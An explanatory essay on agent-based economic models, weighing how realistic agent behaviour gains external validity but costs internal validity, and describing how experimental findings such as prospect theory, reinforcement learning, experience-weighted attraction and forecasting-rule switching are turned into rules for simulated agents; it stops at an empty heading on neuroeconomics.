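# Realistic behaviour in agent-based economic models: what it gains in external validity and costs in internal validity

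## What is an agent-based economic model, and what is the trade-off?

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow rules and interact, and their actions together produce aggregate outcomes. In economics the agents usually stand for people, households or firms, and the outcomes might be house prices, unemployment or the spread of a new product. Economists began to simulate individual households and firms in the late 1950s, but in most economic theory the theorist still writes down what people want and know, assumes that they choose the best available option, and solves the resulting equations.

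An economist who builds an ABM does not have to solve those equations, so the agents can behave more like the people psychologists and experimental economists observe. Wall and Leitner (2020) argue in *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* that models with more realistic agents apply better to the world outside the model, but that it becomes harder to tell what causes their results.

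### The rational-agent benchmark

The rational-agent benchmark is the standard assumption that agents know their options and choose the one with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities, or values, of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, describes a house seller who sets a minimum price each day, takes the best offer above it, and otherwise keeps the house until the next day. The seller's options are the possible minimum prices, and each can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities and values. In Simon's notation, the agent picks the alternative $a$ with the largest $\sum_s V(s)P_a(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$ and $P_a(s)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to it.

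In an invented example, a seller has three days to sell a house, gets one offer a day and cares only about money. The seller knows that each offer will be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000 with equal probability. On the last day the seller must accept any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. On day two, the seller should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept $18,000, while accepting $15,000 is exactly as good as waiting. Reaching day two with the house unsold is worth $16,000 on average, so on day one the seller should refuse $15,000 and accept only $18,000. This strategy earns about $16,667 on average.

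Simon showed that the best minimum price on any day equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers and acting optimally from then on. To meet this benchmark, the seller must know the odds of the possible offers on every remaining day and reason backwards from the last day, but does not need to know tomorrow's offer in advance.

Economists like the assumption partly because it often yields formulas. If two days remain, and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $L$ and $H$, today's best minimum price is $(L+H)/2$. This is a closed-form solution, an explicit formula that gives the model's outcome for any permitted parameter values. The formula also shows which parameters affect the price and by how much. If the highest possible offer rises by $1,000, today's minimum price rises by $500, whatever the other numbers are.

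A model of a whole housing market needs more than one seller, and theorists usually add further assumptions to keep it solvable. Robert Axtell, a computational social scientist, calls the usual combination the "neoclassical sweet spot". *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (Leitner and Wall, 2021) lists its parts as rationality, identical agents, equilibrium and no direct interaction. If the agents are identical, the theorist can solve the problem of one "representative" household and apply the solution to all of them. Equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, for instance because supply equals demand at the going price.

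The absence of interaction is perhaps what newcomers find strangest. In Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's general equilibrium theory, agents can buy or sell as much as they want at the prices on offer but cannot change those prices, according to *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008). They therefore deal with economy-wide prices and interest rates and never with each other, as Axtell points out in *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek*. Game theorists do let agents interact, but they mostly study outcomes in which no agent would gain by acting differently.

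These assumptions can be useful even if they are false, because they make models more tractable. The more tractable a model is, the more of its results economists can derive mathematically, without running it. Axtell holds that economists assume rationality because it is mathematically simple, not because people behave that way. Axtell and Farmer are more sympathetic in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, where they argue that an abstraction can be false as a description and still be valuable if it lets someone solve an otherwise unsolvable model.

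### Inside an agent-based model

Wall and Leitner divide an ABM into agents, an environment and interactions. An agent has goals, some information, and a behavioural rule that determines what it does based on what it knows. In an example from Axtell and Farmer, a firm lowers its prices by 5% whenever its stock exceeds a target. The environment is whatever the agents act in, such as a map, a market or a set of tasks. The interactions determine who deals with whom and in what order. Agents may send each other messages or affect each other indirectly, as when one firm notices what another has done to the market.

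Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from around 1970, is probably the best-known ABM in economics. In the version that Axtell and Farmer describe, equal numbers of red and blue households live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, some of them vacant. In each period, the program goes through the households one at a time and counts how many of each household's eight immediate neighbours share its colour. If at least three do, the household stays; otherwise it moves to a vacant site where at least three would. After the last household, the program stores the new map and any statistics the researcher wants, such as the average share of same-coloured neighbours. The next period starts from that map.

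After enough periods the grid separates into large areas of one colour, although no household prefers segregation. The program contains only the households' rule and the order in which they apply it, with no equation for the level of segregation. The modeller chooses the order, and could instead have all households respond at once to the previous period's map.

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give a general definition that fits this example. A model has many agents, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$. Each has variables $x_{i,t}$ that change over time (here, the household's site) and attributes $a_i$ that do not (its colour). There may also be variables $y_t$ that describe the whole system, and there are usually fixed parameters $\theta$ (the threshold of three neighbours). The model then gives a probability distribution for the present state in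 terms of earlier ones:

$$\{x_{i,t}\}_{i=1}^{N},\, y_t \;\sim\; P\big(\text{earlier } x,\ \text{earlier } y,\ \{a_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\ \theta\big)$$

An agent-based model computes current values from past values instead of solving for a state in which supply equals demand. The system may settle close to an equilibrium, but only if the agents' behaviour takes it there.

A single run proves little. Axtell and Farmer liken it to a very narrow theorem: if agents start in particular states and follow particular rules, they will be in particular states after a given number of interactions. Many ABMs include random draws, so researchers repeat the run many times with different draws and report the range of results.

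Economists do not fully agree on which models count as agent-based. Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, defines them as simulations that replace utility maximisation with rules of thumb, short-sighted reasoning and learning. Axtell and Farmer's survey uses a broader definition that allows for agents who maximise. The broader definition seems more useful for this subject, and under it a model can be agent-based without representing behaviour any more realistically than a textbook model.

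### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by information, memory and computing ability. The phrase appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*, but Simon (1953) had already proposed a model of choice for "organisms of limited computational ability" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a draft for the RAND Corporation.

In his 1955 article, Simon explains that the benchmark requires people to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and attach probabilities to them. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people carry out these computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a simpler procedure. The chooser uses an "aspiration level" to separate satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that is good enough. If good options are easy to find, the aspiration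 level rises. If they are hard to find, it falls or the person searches for new options.

In the house example, the seller starts with a high minimum price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it, all "without ever making probability calculations". In the three-day case above, a seller who starts at $18,000 and comes down by $3,000 a day does exactly as well as the optimal seller, but only by luck. If every possible offer were $6,000 higher, the optimal seller would raise each minimum price by the same amount and average about $22,667. The seller who still started at $18,000 would accept the first offer, whatever it was, and average $21,000. How well a simple rule works therefore depends on the environment, which is the subject of Simon's 1956 companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*.

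The saving in effort can be large. Simon tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal sequences, but searching for a good enough move left fewer than 100 lines to examine. This was one person's rough estimate, though, and the rest of the evidence in the article is even weaker. Simon wrote that psychologists could not yet supply the facts a proper theory would need, and relied on everyday observation of how people choose.

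In standard models, as Wall and Leitner describe them, people choose imperfectly because they lack information. In ABMs, bounded rationality also means that agents may fail to use the information they have. These agents typically compare their present position with a few nearby alternatives and move only if one of them is better. They can therefore get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a much better option exists beyond the alternatives they consider.

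Wall and Leitner, following Axtell, point out that people can maximise expected utility in only one way but can fall short of it in countless ways. A modeller who drops the assumption that people maximise expected utility has to pick one of these alternatives, and the choice can look arbitrary.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Wall and Leitner's terms for the trade-off come from the assessment of empirical research and are easiest to understand through an experiment. A researcher might ask students to sell a fictitious house, give half of them three days and the other half ten, and compare the lowest prices they would accept.

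Construct validity is how well a variable captures the concept it is meant to represent. In this experiment, it depends on whether the lowest price a student will take is a good measure of the student's aspiration level. Internal validity is how securely the researcher can attribute a result to a particular cause within the study. If the deadlines were assigned to students at random, they probably caused the difference in prices. That inference is weaker if students in the ten-day group improved at the task over time, or if many of them left early. External validity is how far the result holds outside the study, for example among people selling their own homes.

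The terms apply to models with some adjustment. The construct validity of Schelling's threshold depends on whether "at least three neighbours of the same colour" fairly represents a household's tolerance. Internal validity depends on whether a researcher can trace the segregation to that threshold and not to something else in the program, such as the number of vacant sites or the order in which households move. Modellers have one advantage over experimenters, since no participant gets bored or drops out and anyone can repeat a run exactly. But it is difficult to separate the effects of the many things they put into the model.

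A conclusion has external validity if it holds in other settings or in real cities. Axtell and Farmer place simulated maps beside a map of Buffalo, New York, based on the 2010 census, and note a "gross similarity". The resemblance is suggestive but weak evidence that the model's explanation is right, since differences in income or discrimination by landlords could sort a city's residents in much the same way.

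### Wall and Leitner's claim

Wall and Leitner discuss "agent-based computational economics", another name for the use of ABMs in economics, in the introduction to a survey for researchers in management accounting, which studies how firms use internal information to make decisions and control what their staff do. They say that, compared with analytical modelling, in which researchers derive results mathematically, the approach brings "more realistic assumptions that increase external validity". Modellers can draw those assumptions from behavioural economics, neuroeconomics and experimental economics. The approach also lets them get results when a closed-form solution is hard to reach.

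According to a footnote to that sentence, internal validity is lower because solving the model no longer makes it fully clear "what exactly drives the results". So lower internal validity here means that researchers understand a result less well than they would in a model solved mathematically. It does not imply that the computer got the result wrong.

The article gives three reasons. Even millions of simulation runs are only examples, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. The parameters of an ABM can be combined in far more ways than anyone can try. What happens during a run may also be too complicated to follow.

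Wall and Leitner also report that management scholars regard internal validity as a particular strength of simulation, on the argument that a program will not run unless the researcher has spelled out every step from cause to effect. This appears to contradict the earlier statement, but both can be true because a simulation gives the researcher more control over causes than field data do and less certainty about them than a proof does.

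Wall and Leitner then compare ABMs with other research methods. Their ratings are judgements based on the literature on each method, not measurements.

| Method compared with ABMs | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical models | Analytical models ahead, because they offer proofs and not numerical examples | ABMs ahead, because of richer settings and more realistic behaviour |
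| Other simulations | Other simulations ahead, because they have fewer variables and algorithms | ABMs ahead, because of more realistic behaviour |
| Laboratory experiments | Depends on the research question | Experiments ahead in using real people, though ABMs have the richer setting |

They rate ABMs and other simulations as equivalent on construct validity, since anyone writing a program must define its variables precisely. They see a similar discipline in analytical models, where the theorist must limit the number of variables to keep the model solvable.

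The comparison with experiments only partly fits the trade-off. A simulated manager with biases and a poor memory is more realistic than a flawless maximiser, but less realistic than a real student in a laboratory. "Realistic" here therefore means realistic by the standards of economic theory.

Wall and Leitner define external validity as the extent to which results generalise to wider contexts, settings or times, but their case for the external validity of ABMs rests largely on how lifelike the models' components are and how many different conditions a researcher can simulate. Neither shows that the results hold in a real firm. A model with very lifelike agents could still generalise badly, for instance because its results depend on parameter values for which nobody has good data. Wall and Leitner acknowledge this danger for simulations in general.

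### Realism, formulas and causes

The claim connects realistic assumptions, the lack of a formula, and uncertainty about causes. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

Some boundedly rational behaviour leads to simple formulas. Suppose a seller with no deadline takes the first offer of at least $15,000. If each day's offer meets that threshold with probability $p$, the house takes $1/p$ days to sell on average. With the three equally likely offers used earlier, $p$ is two thirds and the average is a day and a half. This seller is easier to analyse than the rational one, who has to work backwards from the end.

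Assuming rational agents does not guarantee a closed-form solution. Axtell and Farmer note that such solutions are often difficult or impossible to find in standard economic theory too, and that economists then solve the equations numerically. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, distinguish this kind of computation, which stays faithful to an underlying mathematical model, from true simulation, which directly mimics a process or system. An ABM full of perfect maximisers would be a true simulation and might well have no closed-form solution, but its agents would be no more realistic than those in a textbook model.

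The causes of a model's results can be clear even without a formula. If a researcher lowers the threshold in Schelling's model from three neighbours to zero and runs the program again, the sorting disappears, because no household has any reason to move. This test shows that the threshold causes the sorting, and it is easy because the model has only one behavioural rule and one threshold to vary. A model of a firm or a national economy may have dozens of rules, and changing one can alter what the others do.

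Realism makes the causes of a model's results harder to identify, mostly because more realistic agents usually need more parts, and those parts interact. The agents may need a memory, a way of forming expectations, a way of learning, and differences from one another. Economists dispute whether this loss of internal validity is unavoidable, but it should be smaller when a modeller adds the parts gradually. One way to do this is agentization, which starts from a solved model and relaxes its assumptions step by step. Guerrero and Axtell (2011) describe the procedure in *Using Agentization for Exploring Firm and Labor Dynamics*.

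## How do behavioural and experimental findings become rules for agents?

Simon had to rely mostly on everyday observation, whereas economists now have decades of laboratory experiments. But a finding such as "people dislike losing money more than they like winning it" is too vague for a computer to run. A behavioural rule has to state exactly what an agent does in every situation that can arise in the model, including those no experimenter has tried.

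### From recorded choices to simulated people

*Avatar-based Macroeconomics* (Giulioni, Bucciarelli and colleagues) and *The Agentic Perspective in Experimental Economics* (Macías, 2025) describe similar procedures for turning experimental results into rules. The researcher puts people in a well-defined situation, usually with money at stake, and records what they choose. The researcher then picks a functional form, a formula with a few free parameters that predicts a person's choice from what the person knows, and finds the parameter values that best fit the recorded choices. The agents in the simulation are given those values. Finally, the researcher compares the simulation's output with data, ideally data not used in the estimation. Macías also recommends first working out what perfectly rational players would do, to show how people depart from it.

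Researchers can estimate the parameters for each person separately, for a few types of person, or for everyone at once. Giulioni and colleagues favour separate estimates. They search each subject's data for recurring patterns, fit a rule to them, and build an artificial copy of the subject, which they call an "avatar". A few dozen subjects can then supply the rules for an economy of thousands of agents. However, one person rarely makes enough choices in a session to estimate many parameters precisely, so some differences between avatars may be noise.

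Different formulas cover different parts of behaviour. Prospect theory describes how people value risky outcomes, while Roth-Erev learning and experience-weighted attraction describe how they respond to results. Forecasting rules determine what agents expect to happen next.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People in this theory value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now. The value of a gain or loss $x$ is

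$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

If the exponents $a$ and $b$ are below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The parameter $\lambda$ measures loss aversion: at $\lambda=2$, and with equal exponents, a loss hurts twice as much as a gain of the same size pleases. People also replace each probability $p$ with a decision weight,

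$$w(p)=\frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

where $c$ can differ between gains and losses. When $c$ is below 1, as in the estimates that follow, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated these functions from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did the same with a second set of seven, spaced more closely. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected as the gamble's cash equivalent. Each student valued 56 gambles this way and answered eight further problems, most of which mixed gains with losses.

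Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median $\lambda$ was 2.25, and the median $c$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A modeller can copy these numbers straight into an agent, but the agent will not behave quite like the typical student. Offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum, an agent with the median parameters accepts only if the possible win is at least about $274, whereas the median student asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman offered the estimates as a compact description of their data and put more weight on the qualitative pattern, which 22 of the 25 students showed. These students avoided risk when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and sought it when a loss was likely or a gain unlikely.

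Individual answers were much less regular. When students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their first and second cash equivalents averaged only 0.55. Sorting people into types is one way to keep real differences without copying all of this noise. *Heterogeneity in loss aversion*, a study of field experiments in Vietnam, does this with a mixture model, a statistical method that finds clusters in the estimates, and puts about 20% of the sample in an extremely loss-averse group. An ABM can use this result directly by making a fifth of its agents extremely loss averse, whereas a model with one representative household would have to average them with everyone else.

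Polach and Kukačka (2019), in *Prospect Theory in the Heterogeneous Agent Model*, added loss aversion to a popular agent-based model of asset prices with several kinds of trader. They ran the extended model many times with different random draws and compared its output with the statistical regularities of real financial markets. According to their 2016 working paper, the model's essential mechanics survived the change. A thesis on the same extension, *Prospect Theory and Inertia in a Heterogeneous Agent Model*, reports that the main variables had statistically different distributions after the change, and that the model moved closer to real market dynamics while remaining about as simple as before. Loss aversion therefore affects the output, but some other change to the traders might have brought the model just as close to the data.

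### Roth-Erev learning

Prospect theory does not describe how people change with experience. The simplest learning rules for agents go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which holds that people become more likely to repeat actions that have had good results. Economists call this reinforcement learning. In 1991, the economist Brian Arthur was among the first to fit such a rule to human choices. He had to use an experiment from the early 1950s because psychologists had largely stopped running suitable ones. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes the version that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, which became a standard choice for ABMs.

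In Roth and Erev's rule, an agent has a propensity $q_j$ for each of its $N$ possible actions, and chooses action $j$ with probability

$$p_j(t)=\frac{q_j(t)}{\sum_k q_k(t)}$$

After choosing an action and earning $x$, the agent computes $R=x-x_{\min}$, the amount by which the payoff exceeds the lowest possible one. It then updates every propensity:

$$q_j(t+1)=(1-\phi)\,q_j(t)+\begin{cases}(1-\epsilon)R & \text{if it chose } j\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon}{N-1}R & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

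The forgetting parameter $\phi$ reduces the weight of old experience. The experimentation parameter $\epsilon$ assigns some of the credit to actions the agent did not take, so the agent keeps trying them. The third parameter is the sum of the initial propensities.

In an invented example, a street vendor chooses each morning between the station and the park, and the worst possible day brings in nothing. Both propensities start at 10, with $\phi=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. On day one the vendor goes to the station and takes in $20. The station's propensity becomes $0.9\times10+0.8\times20=25$, and the park's becomes $0.9\times10+0.2\times20=13$. The chance of choosing the station on day two is therefore $25/38$, or 66%.

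| Day | Choice | Takings | Station's propensity afterwards | Park's propensity afterwards | Chance of station next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station | $20 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 66% |
| 2 | Station | $5 | 26.5 | 12.7 | 68% |
| 3 | Park | $30 | 29.9 | 35.4 | 46% |

The vendor never estimates what a day at the park is worth, and doesn't need to know how many other vendors there are or what they are doing. The starting propensities control how fast the vendor learns. If both had been 100, the first day's takings would have raised the chance of choosing the station only to 53%.

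Oddly, the vendor took only $5 on day two and yet became slightly more likely to return, because the rule counts any payoff above the minimum as a success. An experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Erev, which Duffy describes, suggests that people do not behave quite like this. Their subjects chose repeatedly between an option that succeeded 70% of the time and one that succeeded 30% of the time. In one treatment, a success paid 2 and a failure cost 2. In the other, a success paid 4 and a failure paid nothing. Roth and Erev's rule treats the two cases identically, since $R$ is 4 or 0 in both, but the subjects learned to pick the better option less well when failure cost them nothing. Erev and colleagues then changed the formula itself as well as the numbers in it. They replaced the fixed minimum with a reference point that moves with experience, much like Simon's aspiration level, and the new rule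 tracked the difference rather well.

Even the original rule predicts some results that game theory does not. Roth and Erev applied it to three games in which the rational solution gives one player all or nearly all of the gains. Human players approach that solution in two of the games but not in the third, the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The simulated players followed the same pattern across the three games.

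In one of many variants, by Sarin and Vahid, agents assess each action and always pick the one with the highest assessment. After earning $\pi$ from action $j$, an agent changes its assessment from $q_j$ to $q_j+\phi(\pi-q_j)$, where the term in brackets is what neuroscientists call a reward prediction error. This rule has a single parameter and, according to Duffy, often predicts as well as Roth and Erev's and sometimes better.

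### Experience-weighted attraction

After a day at the station, Roth and Erev's vendor gives the park the same small credit whether the park was empty or packed. Belief learners, in contrast, predict what other people will do next from their past behaviour and choose the best response to that prediction. In fictitious play, the classic rule of this type, a player expects opponents to choose each action as often as they have chosen it so far.

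Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two approaches in a single formula. An agent gives each action $i$ an "attraction" $Q_i$, and the update depends on what the action earned or would have earned. In the notation of *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), it is

$$Q_i(t+1)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal N(t)\,Q_i(t)+\left[\delta+(1-\delta)I_i\right]\pi_i}{\mathcal N(t+1)}$$

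$$\mathcal N(t+1)=(1-\alpha)(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal N(t)+1$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the payoff to action $i$ given what the others did, and $I_i$ is 1 if the agent chose $i$ and 0 otherwise. The chosen action gets full credit for its payoff, while every other action gets a fraction $\delta$ of the payoff it would have brought. If the vendor earns $20 at the station and hears that the park would have brought in $30, then with $\delta=0.5$ the station gets a credit of 20 and the park 15. The parameter $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. As accumulated experience $\mathcal N$ grows, each new payoff changes the attractions less. The parameter $\kappa$ determines whether attractions add up past payoffs ($\kappa=1$) or average them ($\kappa=0$).

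The agent then chooses by a logit formula:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes nearly certain to take the action with the highest attraction.

With $\delta=0$ and $\kappa=1$, the agent is a pure reinforcement learner. With $\delta=1$ and $\kappa=0$, it behaves exactly like a belief learner, even without explicit beliefs, because an action's average payoff against opponents' past actions is also its expected payoff if they keep behaving the same way.

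Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three sets of experimental data and used them to predict the rest. The estimates of $\delta$ were generally around 0.5, so players gave options they had passed up about half the credit of the one they took. The rate of forgetting was between zero and about 0.2. The combined rule generally did better than both of its special cases, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), shows that the held-out data were needed, because reinforcement models often did better than belief models on the data used for estimation but worse on the rest.

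The estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 0 to 1 across the data sets, so a modeller simulating a new situation has little idea which value to use. The estimation also gave all players the same parameters, as Camerer and Ho (1998) acknowledge in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*. Camerer, Ho and Chong addressed the first problem in *Functional EWA* by replacing most of the free parameters with functions of the player's experience, leaving only one to estimate. Across ten games, either this version or the full one generally predicted new data best, though one kind of reinforcement learning also did well in games where the rational solution is to randomise.

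### Switching between forecasting rules

In an asset market, what people do depends on what they expect the price to be, and the price depends on what they do. Cars Hommes and colleagues designed "learning-to-forecast" experiments to observe the expectations on their own. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, describe 20 sessions. In each, six people acted as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. They did no trading. A computer traded optimally on their forecasts and set the price by the formula

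$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+r}\left(\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}+\bar y+s_t\right)$$

where $\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average of the six forecasts for the next period, $\bar y$ the average dividend, $r$ the interest rate and $s_t$ a small random shock. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. The closer their forecasts came to the price, the more they earned.

With a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, the asset's fundamental value is $3/0.05=60$. If everyone forecasts 60, the price stays near 60. But if everyone keeps forecasting 70, the price is $73/1.05$, or about 69.5, and all six participants still earn over 99% of the maximum. A shared mistake barely reduces their earnings, so they had only a weak incentive to find the fundamental value.

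In half the sessions, Hommes and colleagues added robot traders that always forecast the fundamental value and gained influence as the price moved away from it.

| Sessions | Set-up | What prices did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Robots, fundamental value 60 | Two converged slowly, two oscillated throughout, two oscillated with shrinking swings, one was irregular |
| 3 | Robots, fundamental value 40 | Large oscillations |
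| 4 | No robots, fundamental value 60 | One converged, three oscillated widely |
| 6 | No robots, no shocks, forecasts of up to 1,000 allowed | Long bubbles followed by crashes |

Under rational expectations, the price would have stayed within about a point of the fundamental value. Participants could not communicate or see each other's forecasts, yet in every session their forecasts soon moved close together.

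Hommes and colleagues estimated a forecasting rule for each of the 84 people in the first 14 sessions. For 63 of them, a simple linear rule based on the last price, the last price change and the person's own last forecast fitted well. People in the sessions that converged often used adaptive expectations, which move the old forecast part of the way towards the latest price. Others followed the trend:

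$$p^{e}_{t+1}=p_{t-1}+\gamma\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$$

The estimates of $\gamma$ ran from 0.4 to 1.3. If everyone follows a trend rule with a low $\gamma$, the price settles down, but if $\gamma$ is 1.1 or above, the price swings more and more widely. Some participants changed rules. One participant used the last observed price as the forecast until period 24 and then began to extrapolate.

Anufriev and Hommes built this into a model in which agents choose from a small set of such rules. Each rule $h$ has a performance score based on its squared forecasting errors, $u_{h,t-1}=-(p_{t-1}-p^{e}_{h,t-1})^2+\eta\,u_{h,t-2}$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the past. The share of agents who use rule $h$ is then

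$$n_{h,t}=\sigma\,n_{h,t-1}+(1-\sigma)\frac{e^{\beta u_{h,t-1}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta u_{k,t-1}}}$$

The fraction on the right is the logit formula again, applied to forecasting rules, and $\sigma$ is the share of agents who do not reconsider their rule in a given period. Suppose two rules have equal shares, only the latest error counts, and the errors were 1 and 2. With $\beta=0.5$, 82% of the agents who reconsider choose the more accurate rule. If a tenth of all agents reconsider, that rule's share of all agents rises from 50% to 53%.

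This model explains how prices can behave differently in markets with identical conditions. If most participants happen to start with adaptive expectations, prices are stable, adaptive forecasts do well and more people adopt them. If most start by following the trend, prices oscillate and trend-following becomes the better forecast. With three free parameters, the model predicted prices better than several models in which everyone uses the same rule, including the rational one, and better than a statistical model that extrapolates from the previous two prices. It did so both on the data used to fit it and on other data.

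The result is impressive for such a small model, but the test was not entirely independent, because Anufriev and Hommes took the rules from people in 14 of the 20 sessions. A separate experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues provides some further support. High forecasts raised the price in half of its markets, as with shares, and lowered it in the other half, as with crops, where farmers who expect a high price grow more. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2011) reports that prices converged to the fundamental value only in the crop-like markets. A switching model with two rules, adaptive and trend-following, reproduced both outcomes, and according to Macías it fitted the share-like markets clearly better than either rule alone.

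### People inside a running model

Laboratory tasks are usually much simpler than the situations agents face in an ABM. Heckbert (2009), in *Experimental economics and agent-based models*, avoided this mismatch by using the ABM as the laboratory. The model represents farms in Queensland, Australia, where fertiliser washes into the waters of the Great Barrier Reef, and simulates a fertiliser permit market that did not yet exist. Growers had no experience of such a market, so a survey could not reveal how they would behave in it.

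A participant logs in, takes over one farm and makes its decisions. The other farms can be run by rational agents, agents that make pricing errors, or other people. Heckbert planned three treatments. In the first, participants chose how much fertiliser to apply and saw the resulting profit. The second added random rainfall that washed away an unknown amount of the fertiliser. In the third, participants offered prices and quantities for permits.

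In trial runs, participants applied more fertiliser once rainfall became uncertain, apparently as insurance. Agronomists have also seen farmers over-apply fertiliser, and have tried to talk them out of it. Heckbert suggests over-application may be a strategic and even rational response to uncertainty. If so, a modeller who coded it as a fixed bias would wrongly predict the effect of any policy that changed the uncertainty. The evidence is thin, however, because the trials were tests of the software on individual participants.

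### Many ways to fall short of rationality

Axtell points out that there is one way to maximise expected utility and countless ways to fall short of it. This is probably the most common objection to behavioural rules, and Giulioni and colleagues call it the "too many degrees of freedom" problem. A modeller who may choose any rule can keep changing it until the output looks right. The match shows that the final rule is sufficient to produce the pattern, but another rule might do so equally well or better.

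The contrast with rationality is somewhat overdrawn, because assuming that agents maximise utility does not determine what they do until someone specifies the utility function. Many games also have several equilibria, and rationality alone does not select one. Duffy describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which groups could settle on either of two equilibria, one of them better for everyone. Given a group's first choices, simple learning rules predicted with remarkable accuracy which equilibrium it would reach, so in this case the boundedly rational model was more definite than the rational one.

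Still, the objection has force against rules that modellers invent without data, and the usual reply is to take the rules from experiments instead. Duffy proposes choosing simple learning rules that also compare well with human behaviour in the laboratory. Giulioni and colleagues go further and argue that estimating rules from individual data supplies the necessary conditions that a good match with aggregate data cannot. This seems too strong, because an estimate shows only that a rule describes certain people in a certain task, and a different formula may describe them equally well.

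Experiments are quite good at eliminating rules. Duffy found very strong evidence that both reinforcement and belief learning predict people's choices better than a game's equilibrium does. Cheung and Friedman estimated how much weight players give to past rounds, and rejected both fictitious play, which weights all rounds equally, and the rule of looking only at the last round.

Choosing among the surviving rules is harder. Reinforcement and belief learning make similar predictions in the simple games that experimenters use, and Duffy calls the comparisons between them "murky" because which one predicts better depends on the game and the data set. Nyarko and Schotter asked players what they expected their opponents to do. The stated beliefs fluctuated far more than fictitious play implies, but they predicted the players' actions better than reinforcement learning or a hybrid of reinforcement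 and belief learning did. People apparently form beliefs, but by a process that no standard rule captures.

In Arifovic and Ledyard's model of public-goods experiments, which Macías describes, the data constrained the agents' preferences much more than how they learn. In these experiments, each person decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Someone who cares only about money should contribute nothing, but people start at around 40% and often give less over time. The model's agents care to varying degrees about their own income, the group's average income and fairness, and they learn by trying out strategies. Calibrated on one 1988 experiment, the model replicated most of the results of several others, which is a more demanding test than predicting held-out data from the same experiment. However, the learning parameters hardly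 affected the fit within a reasonable range.

This ambiguity does not always matter. Theoretical work by Hopkins suggests that reinforcement learning and a noisy form of fictitious play may lead to the same long-run behaviour, and in some markets even traders who bid at random produce prices much like those of human traders. Where the choice of rule does affect the output, experiments leave the modeller with a shortlist, and it would be sensible to test more than one rule from it. The shortlist also comes from sessions that experimenters keep short to avoid boring participants, while an ABM may run for thousands of periods. Whether the rules hold outside the laboratory is a separate question.

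Most modellers have not used even the shortlist. In 2006 Duffy wrote that the "great majority" of agent-based economists did not feel constrained by experiments or other behavioural research. Arthur, who had pioneered fitting learning rules to human data, seems to have later given it up in favour of matching aggregate data. Heckbert could name only two studies that combined ABMs with experiments. The position had improved somewhat by 2021, when Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues reported in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* that several researchers had recently begun to use experimental findings consistently in designing agents. But most of the combined work they found used simulations to explain experimental results, rather than using those results to improve the simulations.

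These are reviewers' impressions, not counts, but there is a practical reason to believe them. Steinbacher and colleagues point out that ABMs have become far more complex than anything an experimenter can set up. EURACE, a large model of the European economy, has nine types of agent, and its firms alone need rules for planning inventories, hiring staff and setting prices. Estimating all of its rules from experiments would require a separate experiment for nearly every decision in the model.

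## What does neuroeconomics add?

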